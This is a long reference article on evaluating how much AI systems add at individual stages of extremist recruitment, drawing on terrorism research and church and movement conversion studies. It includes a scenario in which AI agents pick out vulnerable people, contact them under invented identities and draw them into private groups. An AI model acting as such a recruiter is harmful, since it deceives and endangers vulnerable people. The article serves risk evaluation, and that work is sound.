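# Measuring AI uplift at single stages of extremist recruitment

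## What recruitment pipelines and AI uplift are

Extremist recruitment is the work a group does to gain a new member or someone who will act for it. Members find a likely person, get in touch, answer questions, arrange a meeting and decide whether to trust the newcomer. An AI system can take over one part of this work, for example by writing the first messages while people handle everything after the reply. Anyone judging how dangerous that system is must choose whether to count replies, which come quickly, or recruits, who are the actual concern but may take months to join.

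An invented example shows why the choice of stage matters. Two organisers of a volunteer group that repairs footpaths write to 1,000 residents one spring. 100 people reply, 40 of them turn up to a work day, and 10 of those join. The next spring, an AI system writes the opening messages and 150 people reply. If the same proportions turn up and join as before, 60 people turn up and 15 join. But the organisers may have the tools and time for only 40 beginners a season, in which case 10 people join, as before. An evaluator who measured only replies would report the same 50% increase in both cases.

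### Terms

A recruitment pipeline is the series of stages between a group's first contact with a person and that person joining the group or acting for it. First contact is when a person or system acting for the group first approaches a possible recruit. Each stage has an observable event that shows a person has passed it. In the footpath group, these events are a reply, attendance at a work day and a signed membership form. A stage's conversion rate is the share of people entering it who pass it. In the first spring, the group's rates were 10%, 40% and 25%, which multiply to the 1% of residents who joined.

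Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs and, in some cases, to accept violence in their name. It can happen without a recruiter. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, as reported by the radio station WFMD, warns of people who radicalise online and then attempt attacks with little direction from anyone. Kenneth Yeo, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), describes several such cases involving chatbots in RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026). Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot that reinforced his plan. In 2024, Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots. In Yeo's reading, the chatbots amplified beliefs these people already held. Varga's *The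 Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes AI as an environment in which people radicalise from AI as a tool that groups deliberately use. A recruitment evaluation concerns only the tool, because there is no pipeline to measure unless someone acting for a group makes first contact.

Uplift is how much more someone trying to cause harm can achieve with an AI system than without it. The baseline is what they could achieve using search, older tools and their own labour. For bomb-making the natural comparison is a search engine, but for recruitment it is more often another person. Yeo gives the example of Aman Abdurrahman, an Indonesian militant leader who translated al-Qaeda and Islamic State texts from Arabic while in prison in the early 2010s. His translations moved many Indonesians to pledge allegiance to the Islamic State. Machine translation into Indonesian provides uplift only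 if it improves on what he achieved. The baseline for the same software would be much lower in a language that never had such a translator.

Stage uplift is uplift measured on the outcome of one stage. End-to-end uplift is uplift measured on the final outcome, such as the number of people who join. The AI system in the footpath example produced a stage uplift of 50 replies per 1,000 approaches and an end-to-end uplift of either five members or none. Partial automation is an arrangement in which AI does one or more stages and people do the others.

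Partial automation also complicates measurement because time saved at one stage can improve results at another. An AI system might write no better than the organisers but save them thirty evenings. If the evaluator looks only at the reply rate, the stage uplift is zero. The organisers may spend those evenings telephoning people who replied and then went quiet, in which case the gain would appear at a stage where the AI system wasn't used.

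### What extremists have done with AI

Most documented extremist use of AI is for propaganda. Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), compared Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and networks devoted to nihilistic violence. All four groups used AI to make and edit images and video, though for different purposes. Jihadist supporters favoured religious symbolism, while the extreme right made memes that drew on popular culture. Some of the extreme-right images drew many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok, but such engagement becomes part of a recruitment pipeline only when someone from a group follows it up.

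The volume of this material is easy to overestimate. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) cites an analysis that found AI-generated content in about 2% of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. Islamic State Khorasan Province, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, attracted wide attention in 2024 with news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters, but the format did not become routine.

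In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), Broekaert and Clarke, who monitored Islamic State's online channels, report that the group's supporters use chatbots to translate texts and that its official outlets appear to do the same. They also report that in June 2025 the Khorasan branch's magazine declared the use of AI a personal religious duty. The magazine then withdrew the declaration but left the accompanying advice in print.

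Personalisation matters most to recruitment and has the thinnest record. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (CSIS, 2026) relays a report that at least one al-Qaeda affiliate has offered a guide to using chatbots to radicalise potential recruits. Such a guide is good evidence of intent, but it is unknown whether anyone followed it or with what result. *Automated Recruitment* (Minniti, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that AI already plays a crucial role in recruitment by Islamic State's Khorasan branch and that chatbots adapt their conversation to each person's vulnerabilities. However, the examples Minniti documents are the news bulletins and some training courses for propagandists, and none is a conversation with a recruit.

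Help with planning attacks is the newest use, and the one that has grown most visibly. DW reported in 2026 that extremist groups had used AI chiefly for propaganda for three or four years before analysts saw a marked rise in its use for planning during 2025. The largest count comes from *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the release in which the London organisation Tech Against Terrorism announced its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It reports more than 30 public cases, across at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, in which somebody turned to AI for practical help with terrorism, other extremist activity or mass violence. These cases concern operational help, so they are not evidence that AI recruits extremists. They also don't measure uplift, because there is no baseline for what the attackers would have managed with a search engine. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from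 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, describes a narrower search that found at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It also covers operations and deliberately excludes propaganda.

The best evidence that a group has organised itself around AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the results. Both of the movement's main factions had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions to commanders or to the unit, whose members queried the AI system and sent back advice. This is a working example of partial automation, with people, devices and paid accounts organised around the single task of fighting. Juelich did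 not measure how much the group gained from this arrangement, and the interviews do not show the same arrangement in recruitment.

### Yeo's argument about AI agents

Forecasts go well beyond this record. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has warned that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", a warning discussed by GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology. Broekaert and Clarke think it highly likely that the Islamic State will try to aim messages at very small groups of susceptible people. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, sees extremists' use of AI becoming more organised but places them well behind cybercriminals. The paper mentions recruitment only as a possible use of automated calling tools sold to fraudsters.

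Yeo's article for RSIS gives the fullest account of the mechanism, starting with the labour that recruitment requires. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian in Syria who became one of the Islamic State's most influential recruiters in Southeast Asia in 2015 and 2016, used Facebook and Telegram in an informal, personal style that official media channels lacked. Recruiting this way is slow, and one person can keep up only so many conversations. Chatbots reduce the labour of each conversation. AI agents, which can plan, use digital tools and divide a task among subordinate agents, could also reduce the work surrounding it. In Yeo's scenario, these agents identify people who may be vulnerable, contact them under invented identities, keep up a personal exchange with each and draw them into private communities, while the human recruiter concentrates on strategy.

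Yeo names two technical requirements. The system must be persuasive, which he thinks existing models already are. It must also be capable of credible first contact, which he thinks has not yet been achieved, because an agent needs social media accounts that it can create and run to reach people. He therefore wants laws against unsolicited outreach by AI agents, and platforms that tie each online identity to a human being. He says there is currently no evidence of the organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. The al-Qaeda affiliate's guide that CSIS mentions qualifies this slightly, as a sign that somebody has tried to organise it.

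The need to make first contact limits a fully automated recruiter much more than a partly automated one. In the footpath group, the organisers send the messages from their own accounts, and the AI system only has to write them. So even if AI agents cannot yet recruit on their own, we can infer little from that about a group that uses AI for one stage and runs the others itself. Yeo expects agents to scale up recruitment, not to change the process fundamentally. Whether more outreach yields more recruits depends on the stages that people still run.

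### The sceptics' case

Many terrorism researchers expect less uplift. Writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue that generative AI helps terrorists do familiar propaganda and research tasks faster and more cheaply, rather than giving them new abilities. They are more doubtful about recruitment. In their account, becoming a terrorist remains a human and socially embedded process that nobody has shown how to automate. People resist persuasion and filter what they read through their existing beliefs and their friends. Everyone can also produce cheap content, so a group that doubles its output competes for the same attention against rivals, advertisers and governments that have doubled theirs. Supporters may also think less of a movement that uses AI to write its messages, which is a particular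 risk for jihadists because they prize religious authority.

In the publicly known cases of operational use that Wells reviewed in September 2025, AI gave attackers nothing that would have been hard to get by other means. He also found little evidence that extremist propaganda had surged, reached new audiences more easily or resonated more with existing ones. He compares extremists with organised criminals, who took up the same tools quickly and profited from them in fraud. The tools are cheap and easy to use, so lack of money or skill does not explain the difference between the two groups well. One explanation he offers is that extremists tried AI and gained rather little.

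Juelich's interviews weaken the sceptics' claim about adoption, which Wells called ad hoc and experimental, because they describe specialist units with trainers and subscriptions. Her findings do not weaken the sceptics' view of recruitment. Broekaert and Clarke come closest to a neutral judgement on that question. They find little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda and translation have enlarged the Islamic State's audience or its recruitment, but add that even a handful of extra supporters could have lethal consequences.

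It is unclear how much can be concluded from "little evidence", because Broekaert and Clarke did not monitor private chats, where a recruiter's conversations would take place. No source here compares the number of recruits a group gained with AI to the number it would have gained without it. The research on persuasion is also inconclusive. Glazzard and his co-authors in CTC Sentinel consider fears of micro-targeting drastically overblown, while Broekaert and Clarke cite studies in which AI-enabled political micro-targeting worked and could be scaled up. Both sides mainly discuss messages, and a patient exchange over several weeks may have a different effect.

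The sceptics' distinction between efficiency and transformation is also not very reassuring, because efficiency alone can increase recruitment. Wanndy's style of recruitment was rare because it took so much labour. If a group is limited by labour at some stage, greater efficiency there brings in more people, but it may bring in no more if the limit is something else.

An evaluator could therefore answer the opening question in three ways. The first is to measure single stages, where events are frequent and the AI system's contribution is fairly easy to see. The second is to measure end to end, because 50 extra replies may lead to five new members or none. The third is the sceptic's answer, which is to expect little effect on either measure, or at least on the number who join, because joining depends on personal ties that an AI system writing first messages does not supply. CSIS analysts point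 out that people have often entered extremist movements through friends, relatives and religious communities.

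## Dividing recruitment into stages that can be tested

Before measuring a stage, an evaluator has to decide what counts as passing it. Suppose the footpath group received 100 replies in the first spring, including 5 requests not to write again, and 150 replies in the second spring, including 45 such requests. Counting every reply gives a gain of 50%, while leaving out the refusals gives a gain of about 11%, from 95 to 105. Each stage therefore needs a written definition of who enters it, which event counts as passing and how long a person has to pass.

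Sociologists and psychologists have proposed many sequences of steps by which people join unusual or violent groups. These sequences could supply stages to test, but most describe changes in a person's mind, which nobody can observe as they happen.

### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

The best-known sequence comes from *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), a study of a very small religious group that later writers identify as the first American followers of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. A missionary from Korea arrived in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and gained five committed converts in two years. The group then moved to a West Coast city and gained 15 more by mid-1963. Lofland and Stark observed the group from within and interviewed converts, their families and people who had shown interest without converting. They counted 21 converts, including the missionary,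 and had full information on 15 of them.

Lofland and Stark proposed seven conditions for conversion, which they considered individually necessary and jointly sufficient. They compared the sequence to a funnel because each condition reduces the number of people still available for conversion. The first three describe the person before contact with the group, and the other four describe the encounter.

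1. **Tension.** The person feels a lasting and acute gap between life as it is and life as it should be. Lofland and Stark concede that many people who never convert have worse troubles.
2. **A religious approach to problems.** The person looks for a religious explanation of these troubles, and not a psychiatric or political one. One former soldier alternated between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward, unable to decide between the two.
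3. **Seeking.** Conventional churches have disappointed the person, who is now searching for a better religious answer.
4. **A turning point.** The person meets the group when an old commitment has ended or broken down, for example after leaving college or moving to a new town.
5. **A bond with a member.** Friendship or affection develops, or already exists, often while the person still doubts the doctrine.
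6. **Weak ties outside the group.** Friends and relatives are absent, distant or unaware of what is happening, so nobody holds the person back.
7. **Intensive interaction.** Daily contact with committed members turns a believer into someone who works for the group.

The last condition separates "verbal converts", who professed belief and whom members thought sincere but who did nothing for the group, from "total converts", who gave it their time and money. The missionary's first five American converts agreed with her for many months before they did any work for the group, and they began only after she moved into the home of two of them. If an evaluator had treated professed belief as the final stage, all five would have counted as recruits months too early.

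People can also keep believing a group's message after they break with the group. One newly married student broke away for his wife's sake while he still thought the message was probably true, and he took months to lose his belief entirely.

The evidence for the model is thin. Lofland and Stark built it from the same few converts whose behaviour it explains, so its fit to those cases does not test it independently. They warned that it might not generalise. Edward Breschel writes in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* that Lofland later said he had intended it only as an example of how to model one particular movement.

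### Snow and Phillips's criticism

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, checked the seven conditions against a much larger group, the American branch of the Japanese Buddhist movement Nichiren Shoshu. Snow took part for a year and a half as a nominal convert. The researchers also randomly sampled 504 members' testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which were detailed enough to check most of the conditions.

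The testimonies may be weak evidence for the tension condition. In 69% of them, members recalled problems such as a lack of purpose, and each member named three problems of some kind on average. But ordinary Americans reported plenty of problems too. In a 1957 survey, for example, 75% reported difficulties raising their children. Several members also said they had noticed their problems only after they took up the movement's chanting. Snow and Phillips infer that converts learn a new way of describing their past, so a troubled past may be a product of conversion rather than its cause.

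The same doubt applies to turning points. About 72% of the testimonies mention an event, such as a divorce or a lost job, that an outsider might call a turning point. But members usually reserved the term for a moment when their faith deepened, which tended to come after they had joined.

Other conditions were missing in most cases. Only 22% had approached their problems in religious terms or been religious seekers. Lofland and Stark saw ties outside the group as an obstacle, but 82% had joined through such ties, to friends or relatives who were already members. Snow and Phillips kept only two of the seven conditions, the bond with a member and intensive interaction, and they consider conversion highly improbable without them.

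Their data are also limited because the testimonies come from committed members, in a newspaper that served partly as a recruiting aid. They omit the friends and relatives who said no, so the 82% is a share of converts, not a conversion rate. Although Snow and Phillips dismiss the need for weak outside ties in some groups, they suggest that recruits to communal groups, or to groups that the public sees as revolutionary or peculiar, may need to loosen such ties. Many extremist groups fit that description.

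The criticism means that evaluators cannot use a stage if the only evidence that someone passed it is what that person says after joining, because joining may have changed that account. Evaluators would do better to record tension and turning points before a test starts, as background facts about the participants. Contact with members is easier to use as a stage because messages, calls and attendance can leave dated records.

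### Stage models of extremism

Quintan Wiktorowicz studied al-Muhajiroun, an Islamist group based in Britain, and described a sequence similar to Lofland and Stark's. An experience unsettles a person's beliefs, and a period of religious seeking follows. They then come to accept the group's worldview and are finally socialised through its lessons and activities.

In Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism", almost everyone stays on the ground floor, however unfairly treated they feel. A few people climb to the third floor, where they come to see terrorism as morally justified, and fewer still to the fourth, where they join a terrorist group. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, object that the staircase presents the move from the third floor to the fourth as just one more step. They see it as the shift from radical opinion to radical action,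 and they model the two separately. If they are right, an AI system that changes people's survey answers has not produced any uplift in recruitment unless someone also acts differently.

J. M. Berger's account of the Islamic State is easier to turn into observable events because it describes what recruiters do. In *Tailored Online Interventions* (CTC Sentinel, 2015), he estimates that at least 46,000 Twitter accounts supported the organisation in late 2014. He argues that propaganda alone is not enough to win over a typical recruit, so small teams worked on individuals. In *Step-by-Step Online CVE*, he summarises the process as a five-part template that starts with discovery and varies with the person's disposition. He attributes part of the group's success to social media, which let it sift through more potential recruits than before.

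Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, offer a framework designed for AI. It has four stages:

- **Exposure:** recommendation algorithms bring a person into contact with extreme material.
- **Reinforcement:** repetition makes the material seem normal and credible.
- **Group integration:** human members, and possibly chatbots, provide a sense of belonging.
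- **Violent extremist action:** a small number of people go on to commit violence.

Kunst and colleagues, like Yeo, argue that AI eases the limit human labour puts on recruitment. Their paper reviews other research and contains no new measurements. In the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026), Obaidi himself cautions that AI does not create radicalisation out of nothing.

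The framework is awkward to use for testing recruitment because exposure often involves no recruiter, only an algorithm that promotes whatever holds people's attention. The same technology can also be used at several stages. A swarm of automated accounts can spread posts during exposure, fake a consensus during reinforcement and pose as a community during group integration. A finding that such accounts are effective therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies the stage.

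Kunst and colleagues cite an experiment in which YouTube's recommendations did not, on average, radicalise users further, but they argue that violent extremism is so rare that it may not show up in an average. This is a fair point, but it makes their framework hard to refute, because an experiment of ordinary size would include few or none of the people the framework is about.

### Who makes the first move

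Some recruits approach the group themselves. The sociologist Ziad Munson collected the life histories of 82 American anti-abortion activists for his book *The Making of Pro-Life Activists*. Only 13% were "self starters" whose convictions had led them to contact an organisation, according to Christianity Today's *The Accidental Activists* (2010). The share could be quite different in an extremist movement.

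Even a few self-starters can distort a measurement. Suppose 40 of the footpath group's 100 repliers come to a work day, along with 12 residents who saw a poster and had never received a letter. If the evaluator counts everyone present, the measured conversion rate from reply to attendance rises from 40% to 52%. If the poster goes up in the same spring that the AI system starts writing letters, the evaluator will attribute the poster's effect to the system.

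Evaluators should therefore count people who approach the group themselves in a separate column, starting at the stage where they first appear. These people should not be excluded, because a group might use AI mainly to answer enquiries, and theirs would then be the conversion rate the evaluator wants to know.

### Whether belief comes before belonging

Munson's main finding is that pro-life activists first take part before their beliefs are developed. Daniel Cere's review in Commonweal (2009) describes Munson's sequence as a turning point in life, contact through people the person already knows, some first activity, and only then developed beliefs and full participation. Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* reports that many activists went to their first event with a friend or relative, hardly knowing what it was about. Munson says there that almost one in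 four had held pro-choice beliefs at some point before joining. Christianity Today puts the share who were ambivalent or pro-choice before taking part at about half.

These are also recollections, so Snow and Phillips's warning applies. An activist may exaggerate a change of heart or forget ever having had doubts. Cere thinks Munson is partly right about the first activity, but that it already invites the newcomer to identify with the movement. If so, belief and belonging grow together.

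How far the finding extends to extremist groups is uncertain. The anti-abortion movement is large and mostly operates in the open, and trying it out may take only an evening. A clandestine group has good reason to keep undecided visitors away, so belief may have to come earlier. Because the order probably differs between groups, a general scheme should not include belief as a stage. The evaluator can still ask about beliefs at every stage and report the answers separately.

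### People who skip or repeat stages

Moghaddam's floors come in a fixed order. Lofland and Stark's original paper allows the order of stages in time to vary, although Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, describe the model as seven "logically ordered stages" that converts must pass through. Kunst and colleagues expect people to move back and forth between stages or leave altogether.

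Multiplying conversion rates gives the right total only if nobody skips a stage. Suppose 8 of the 40 residents at the work day received a letter but never replied. Then only 32 of the 100 repliers came, and multiplying 10% by 32% predicts 32 people from 1,000 letters. To reach 40, the evaluator has to add a second route for the 8 of the 900 non-repliers who came anyway.

Counting the same person more than once causes a different error. Someone who stops engaging in May and returns in August should be counted once at each stage, on the date they first passed it. Otherwise an AI system that only keeps the same people chatting for longer would appear to have reached more people.

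### A five-stage scheme

The rest of this reference uses five stages. The last includes vetting, in which a group checks that a possible recruit is committed and is not an informer.

| Stage | A person has passed it when | In the footpath group |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | an approach by a person or system acting for the group reaches them | the letter arrives |
| Reply | they answer within two weeks, other than to refuse | a resident writes back with a question |
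| Regular conversation | they exchange messages or calls with the group on at least four separate days in a month | a resident and an organiser write to each other every week |
| Meeting the group | they take part in a live gathering, in person or online, with at least two human members | a resident comes to a work day |
| Joining after vetting | the group accepts them after its checks and they complete a first task for it | the organisers check references, and the new member signs the form and works a first shift |

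The time limits and the number of days are arbitrary. An evaluator can choose others, but must fix them before the test and apply them equally to the AI system and the baseline. Recruitment can also be divided differently. The sociologists Klandermans and Oegema, for example, proposed four steps towards taking part in a protest.

Several details of the scheme come from the research above. A bond with a member doesn't form on a specific date, so the scheme uses regular conversation and meeting the group as proxies. These are imperfect, because a person can write every week without becoming attached to anyone. The scheme requires two human members so that a chatroom full of automated accounts doesn't count as the group. The first task excludes people like Lofland and Stark's verbal converts, who agree with the group but do nothing for it.

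The scheme works best for approaches to strangers and badly for recruitment among friends and relatives. A man who recruits his brother has talked with him regularly for decades, so nobody can date the first contact. An evaluator could use the first mention of the group instead, but people rarely record it. This gap is serious because 82% of the converts in Snow and Phillips's sample came in through friends or relatives.

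This division into stages also fits badly where people act for a group without joining it. The Islamic State looked online for individuals who would act on its behalf, and such a person may never meet a member or go through any vetting. In such cases, the evaluator can replace the last two stages with a single stage whose event is completing a task. Any test has to use a harmless task. Loose online networks may have no membership, so their pipeline might end at regular conversation or at a live gathering.

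Finally, people sometimes join in groups. The missionary's first five American converts were a married couple, two of their neighbours and the husband's workmate. Once one of them was interested, the others became easier to reach, so the five are not independent results. An evaluator should assign each such group as a whole to either the AI system or the baseline, and analyse it as one unit.

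## Where churches and protest movements lose potential recruits

Churches and protest movements recruit openly, and some count the people they approach as well as those who join. An evaluator can use their records to look for the bottleneck, the stage where an improvement would add the most recruits. If the bottleneck is first contact, an AI system that writes or sends opening messages deserves close attention. If it comes later, getting more replies to those messages may add hardly any members.

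### Conversion rates in Washington State

In 1980 the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge published conversion rates for people whom Mormon missionaries had contacted. Their data covered every missionary in Washington State in 1976 and 1977. Stark recalls in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* that the figures came from Armand Mauss, a sociologist and church member. Everton's *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013) reproduces their table, which sorts the contacts by what a Mormon friend or relative had done beforehand.

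| What the friend or relative did | Share of missionary contacts that led to a conversion |
|---|---|
| Nothing (missionaries called door to door) | 0.1% |
| Suggested the person, but missionaries did not mention the friend's name | 7% |
| Suggested the person, and missionaries mentioned the name | 8% |
| Set up an appointment with the missionaries | 34% |
| Hosted the meeting with the missionaries at home | 50% |

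Everton concludes that churches do better by befriending outsiders than by calling on strangers. That may be good advice, but much of the 500-fold gap between the first row and the last probably arises because the counts in the two rows start at different stages, so the gap does not measure the effect of friendship.

A door-to-door call is a first contact, while a meeting in a friend's home comes near the end of a process that may have lasted months. Ensign's *How to Share the Gospel* (1974), a guide in the church's magazine, lists 13 steps for members, the last of which is asking the missionaries to teach someone at home. It also advises members to work with more than one family, because they may need to try several before finding one that is ready. Families who were not ready never met the missionaries, so the 50% figure excludes them. Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, also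 observes that missionaries often arrive only after friends or relatives have made a person seriously interested.

The footpath group gained ten members in its first spring. They were 1% of the residents who received its letters and 25% of those who came to a work day, so the conversion rate depends heavily on the starting point. Comparing the 25% with another group's 1% of letter recipients would suggest a 25-fold advantage that doesn't exist.

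Some recruitment routes also reach people who were already more likely to join, a problem called selection. Members suggest friends who they think might be interested, while a missionary going door to door talks to whoever answers.

The two referral rows give some idea of how much mentioning a friend's name matters. In both, a member had picked the person out, but the missionaries mentioned the member's name in only one. The rate was 8% with the name and 7% without it. Even without the name, the rate was 70 times the rate for door-to-door calls, so most of the gap between referrals and door-to-door calls must come from something else. It could come from whom the members chose or from what they had already told their friends about the church. The comparison is only a rough guide, because nobody randomized when to withhold the name.

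Friends may still have a large effect. To measure it, a researcher would need to start with one list of people, randomly assign how each is approached, and count everyone from first contact. A test of AI needs the same precaution. If the AI system answers enquiries while human recruiters write to strangers, the system will look far better than the recruiters even if it is worse at recruiting.

The percentages also don't show how many converts each route produced, because that depends on the number of contacts in each row. Ten thousand door-to-door calls at 0.1% would produce ten converts, and so would 20 home meetings at 50%.

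### Recruitment through acquaintances

In 1980, David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson studied how existing members of movements had joined. They compiled figures for movements as different as the March of Dimes, an American health charity, and Catholic Pentecostals. According to Everton's 2013 account, all but one of the groups had recruited more than half of their members through relatives, friends or acquaintances, and several had recruited more than 90% that way. The exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which required members to cut their ties with outsiders. This left them with no friends to bring in, so the movement recruited strangers in public places.

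These figures, like the 82% that Snow and Phillips found among American Buddhists, are shares of members, so they don't show that friends are easier to recruit. Suppose nine of the footpath group's ten new members already knew an organiser. If the organisers had approached 900 acquaintances and 100 strangers, 1% of each joined, and most new members were acquaintances only because the organisers approached more of them.

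The pattern has disputed exceptions. Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, comes close to calling recruitment through social ties a law for successful religious groups. But he also cites Vala and O'Brien, who contend that China's illegal house churches recruit many people from outside their members' networks. Stark and Wang, however, report that 90% of rural Chinese Christians first met the religion through somebody they knew. König (1999), in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, argues that New Age movements attract people who lack close-knit networks, whereas most social movements recruit from within such networks.

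McAdam's research on Freedom Summer allows a fairer comparison. The 1964 campaign took American college students to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. Some applicants went, while others failed to show up. Both groups had passed the earlier stages and said they were willing, so a difference between them is less likely to reflect initial interest. In Everton's summary, the main difference was whether the student had a tie to someone who was going or already involved in the civil rights movement.

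However, according to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people become involved in social movements, 90% of the volunteers had already been active in a movement or civic organisation, a higher share than among the no-shows. Students with more experience of activism would also tend to know more activists. Later work by McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen found that past membership predicted involvement only when a person had developed a strong identity as an activist and social ties reinforced it. Having a friend who is going may therefore matter partly because it indicates that a student is already involved in activism.

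The Freedom Summer study is useful to an evaluator because it identifies a loss of potential recruits very late in the process, after they had filled in an application. An AI system that produced more applications would not have directly affected this loss.

### Why groups approach strangers at all

Jehovah's Witnesses do an enormous amount of door-to-door work, although only one call in a thousand leads to a conversion. *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly* (Stark and Iannaccone, 1997) reports that Witnesses did about 1.1 billion hours of missionary work in 1994 and baptised about 1.5 million people over five years. Using the average number of baptisms per year, that is roughly 3,600 hours per baptism. An American Witness who did the average 17 hours a month would need almost 18 years to work that many hours. Winning an outsider probably took even longer, since some of the people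 baptised must have grown up in Witness families.

Growth doesn't always depend on such calls. Stark and Iannaccone mention that Zambia had the highest rate of Witness membership in the world, although its law barred Witnesses from going house to house or preaching to anyone they did not know personally. One country is weak evidence, and the ban may have come after much of the growth, but the case shows that a group can be very large where it is not allowed to approach strangers.

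One reason to make the calls anyway is their effect on the caller. Stark suggests that a mission may do more for the commitment of the Mormons who go on one than for the number of converts. Young missionaries spend years preparing, then defend their religion in public every day. Those who win converts would feel they were letting those converts down if they later left the church themselves. If Stark is right, a group that hands first contact to an AI system loses some of the commitment that this work builds in its members. Counting replies would not measure that loss, which would appear later as members drifting away.

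Strangers can also lead a group to people it doesn't yet know. Stark argues that a movement that mostly attracts isolated people grows slowly, because each new member connects it to few others. Rapid growth needs converts who connect it to new networks of friends and relatives. Late in 1830, the Mormon church's first year, travelling missionaries converted Sidney Rigdon, a preacher in Ohio, who then recruited more than a hundred members of his congregation. The whole church had 280 members at the end of that year.

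Social ties and outreach to strangers can therefore work together, but a conversion rate counts Rigdon as one recruit. It leaves out the hundred people who followed and gives the same weight to a convert with no friends. To count later recruits in the footpath group, an evaluator would record whether each new member brings in anyone else and credit those people to the letter that recruited the first member.

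### A year of records from a Brazilian mission

The Washington table compares different people reached in different ways. Weekly records from a single mission let researchers hold more circumstances constant. Poulsen (2026), in *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?*, analysed such records from the Mormon mission based in Santa Maria, southern Brazil, where he had been a missionary. The 2011 records cover 233 missionaries, who worked in pairs in about 90 areas.

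In an average week, a pair found eight new people who agreed to a second visit. They taught about 15 lessons on their own and five with a local church member present. They baptised roughly one person every four and a half weeks, or 0.22 per week.

Poulsen wanted to know which of these activities led to baptisms. Some missionaries believe the main task is to find the rare person who is ready to join, in which case approaching more strangers should help. Others believe people join because they get to know the congregation, in which case bringing a member to the lesson should help.

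His regression compares weeks in which the same missionaries worked in the same area, and adjusts for times of year that were good or bad for the whole mission. It estimates how many more baptisms would follow if a pair taught one more lesson with a member than usual in a week, while their other lessons, new people and approaches to strangers were no different in that week and the five before it. It does the same for each of the other activities.

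An extra 100 lessons with a church member present was associated with 1.58 more baptisms the following week, about 1.8 times the 0.86 for lessons without a member. Neither extra approaches to strangers nor extra people who agreed to be taught predicted an increase in baptisms, even when Poulsen looked as far as 11 weeks ahead.

Selection may affect the lesson figures too. Missionaries might try harder to bring a member along when a person already seems likely to join, so the member's presence would partly reflect how promising the recruit was. If members simply attended when they were free, the figures would come closer to measuring the effect of their presence. Poulsen thinks both happened but cannot separate them, because the records contain weekly totals and do not follow individuals. He tried to use local rainfall as a source of chance variation in the missionaries' work, but it did not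 predict what they did.

Approaching strangers leads to baptisms mainly by leading to lessons, so a comparison that holds lessons constant could hide the effect of this first contact. Poulsen therefore reran the analysis without holding the other activities constant, and the result for first contact was similar.

Even so, he could have missed a small effect. In his step-by-step estimates, each extra approach was associated with 0.035 more people agreeing to be taught. Each of those people was associated with about 0.45 more lessons without a member present in the same week, and each such lesson with 0.0086 more baptisms. Multiplying these figures gives about one extra baptism for every 7,400 extra approaches. The calculation is rough because it combines separate regressions, but an effect of that size would be very hard to see in one year of weekly totals. It is therefore safer to conclude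 that approaching more strangers added very little in this mission than that it added nothing.

The same estimates suggest why it added so little. When missionaries found an extra person to teach, they did not teach any more lessons with a member present. The additional people received only lessons without a member, which were less strongly linked to baptism. The footpath group would have a similar problem if it wrote to more residents but had no member free to walk the paths with those who replied.

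Poulsen found no increase in baptisms within four weeks when a missionary pair received more referrals from church members. This is the study's most surprising result, because more referrals should lead to more baptisms if existing friendships drive conversion. He concludes that in this mission the new ties people formed with members during the lessons mattered more than the ties they already had.

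That conclusion goes somewhat too far. For each extra referral, the missionaries contacted only about 0.24 more referred people in that week and the next, so many of the extra names may have gone unused. The 7% and 8% in the Washington table, by contrast, describe contacts that missionaries actually made. The Brazilian result supports the more modest idea that a tie formed during recruitment can matter as much as an existing one. This is relevant to AI because a group that approaches strangers starts with no ties and has to create them.

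Poulsen also found large differences between individual missionaries. His model explained 26% of the variation in baptisms. Which missionaries were working in an area accounted for 39% of that explained variation, while all their recorded activities combined accounted for only 16%. In a test of an AI system, if the better recruiters happen to be the ones who use it, their skill will look like uplift. To avoid this, the same recruiters should work both with and without the system, or the evaluator should randomly assign who uses it.

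Some people who study missionary work would keep the effort on finding people. Cumorah's *The Law of the Harvest*, a guide to missionary methods, cites church estimates that finding people makes up at least two-thirds of the work, and a church leader's statement that the average missionary in North America spends only nine hours a week teaching.

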